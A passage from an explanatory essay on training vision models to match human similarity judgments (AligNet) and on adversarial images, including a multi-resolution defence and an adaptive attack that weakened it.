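The gains were largest for the broadest distinctions, as the researchers had predicted. For example, an ordinary classifier put lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after training it put them near other animals. The student models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad distinctions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5 after training.

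The students scored up to 68.6% on broad distinctions, but a student can beat the human figure and still have a lot of room to improve. The human figure is how often one person matches the majority of the others, while a model's score is how often it matches the majority of the whole group. Suppose that in every triplet, 70% of people would pick the starfish and 30% the cat, and that five people answer each one. One person would match the majority of the other four about 61% of the time, if we split ties evenly. A model that always picked the starfish would match the majority of all five about 84% of the time.

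Training on human judgments also made the students better at other tasks. In 32 of 40 tests, they became more accurate at classifying pictures from a single example of each class. DINOv2's score for recognising pet breeds rose by a factor of 2.7. All the models improved on tests where the new pictures show different subtypes from the training pictures. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify.

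These gains are encouraging because making a model slightly more human-like doesn't always help, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths found across 491 models. But part of the improvement may come from copying SigLIP, which was already a strong model, rather than from the human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this for similarity judgments by comparing an AligNet model with one that lacked the human alignment. When the two models gave different answers, every participant agreed more often with AligNet. This doesn't show where the classification gains came from.

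AligNet also gives each picture one fixed representation, regardless of what else is shown. Born and colleagues found that adjusting for context improved predictions of people's choices even for models already trained with AligNet. Because AligNet pools everyone's answers, its student models learn the average structure but none of the stable differences between people.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well on Levels as the better vision models before AligNet training, or slightly better, but much worse than the trained students. Neither Gemini model is current, and most comparisons with human object judgments used even older systems, so these results don't establish how close the leading models of 2026 come. They suggest that general ability hadn't closed the gap by 2025, and that a fairly small amount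 of human data could close much of it.

### Images that fool models but not people

None of these tests used pictures designed to cause errors. Researchers have known since 2013 that such pictures are easy to make. An attacker starts with a photograph of a mug that the model classifies correctly. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the model towards "toaster", changes every pixel a little in that direction, and repeats. The result, called an adversarial image, still looks to a person like the same photograph of a mug, but the model classifies it as a toaster, often with great confidence.

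Random noise of the same strength has hardly any effect because its changes mostly cancel out. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 brightness values. Suppose that a barely visible change to any one of them shifts the balance between "mug" and "toaster" by 0.0001, and that "mug" is ahead by 5. If the changes are random, about half favour each label, and the typical overall shift is √150,528 × 0.0001, or about 0.04. If an attacker chooses the direction of every change, the shifts add up to about 15, which puts "toaster" ahead. Real networks aren't this simple, but the same effect explains much of their weakness.

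Testing the model on more photographs wouldn't reveal the problem. An ordinary photograph almost never contains the exact pattern an attacker would calculate, so a model could match people's judgments on a million test pictures and still have an adversarial image very close to every one of them. AligNet's improvement on ImageNet-A isn't evidence of protection either, because nobody optimised those pictures against a model, although they are difficult.

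Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in 2024 that is partly inspired by human vision. Their network processes several versions of each picture at once, from sharp to very coarse, with small random shifts and noise. It also combines predictions from several of its layers, so an attacker has to fool many of them together. Because tiny changes tend to vanish in the coarse versions, an attacker can change the label only by altering larger features, which people can see.

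When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked this network by changing a picture until it gave the picture a different label, the changes resembled the new object. They could also start from a blank picture, raise the network's score for one label step by step, and get an image that a person would recognise. Such a recognisable image is a much stronger sign of a shared category than accuracy on photographs, because it tests what the network scores as the best possible example.

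However, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr soon reported that the defence was much weaker than it seemed. Its randomness and its way of combining predictions made it hard for standard attacks to calculate which way to change each pixel, so they failed to find adversarial images that still existed. Attacks adapted to the defence cut the network's accuracy to less than a third of what its designers had reported. The pictures may therefore be recognisable partly because the search that produced them was weak.

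How far a search can go matters as much as how the model learned. Mahner and colleagues also generated pictures to score as high as possible on the dimensions they had found in VGG-16, a network with no such defence, and the pictures fitted the names people had given those dimensions. But they used an image generator trained on photographs, so the search could produce only fairly natural-looking pictures. An attacker who can change pixels freely doesn't have that limit. The same problem would arise if the machine that designs the cheapest possible cup used a trained model to judge its designs. The more freely the machine could search, the less confident we could be, from the model's high score on human similarity judgments, that people would call the winning design a cup.
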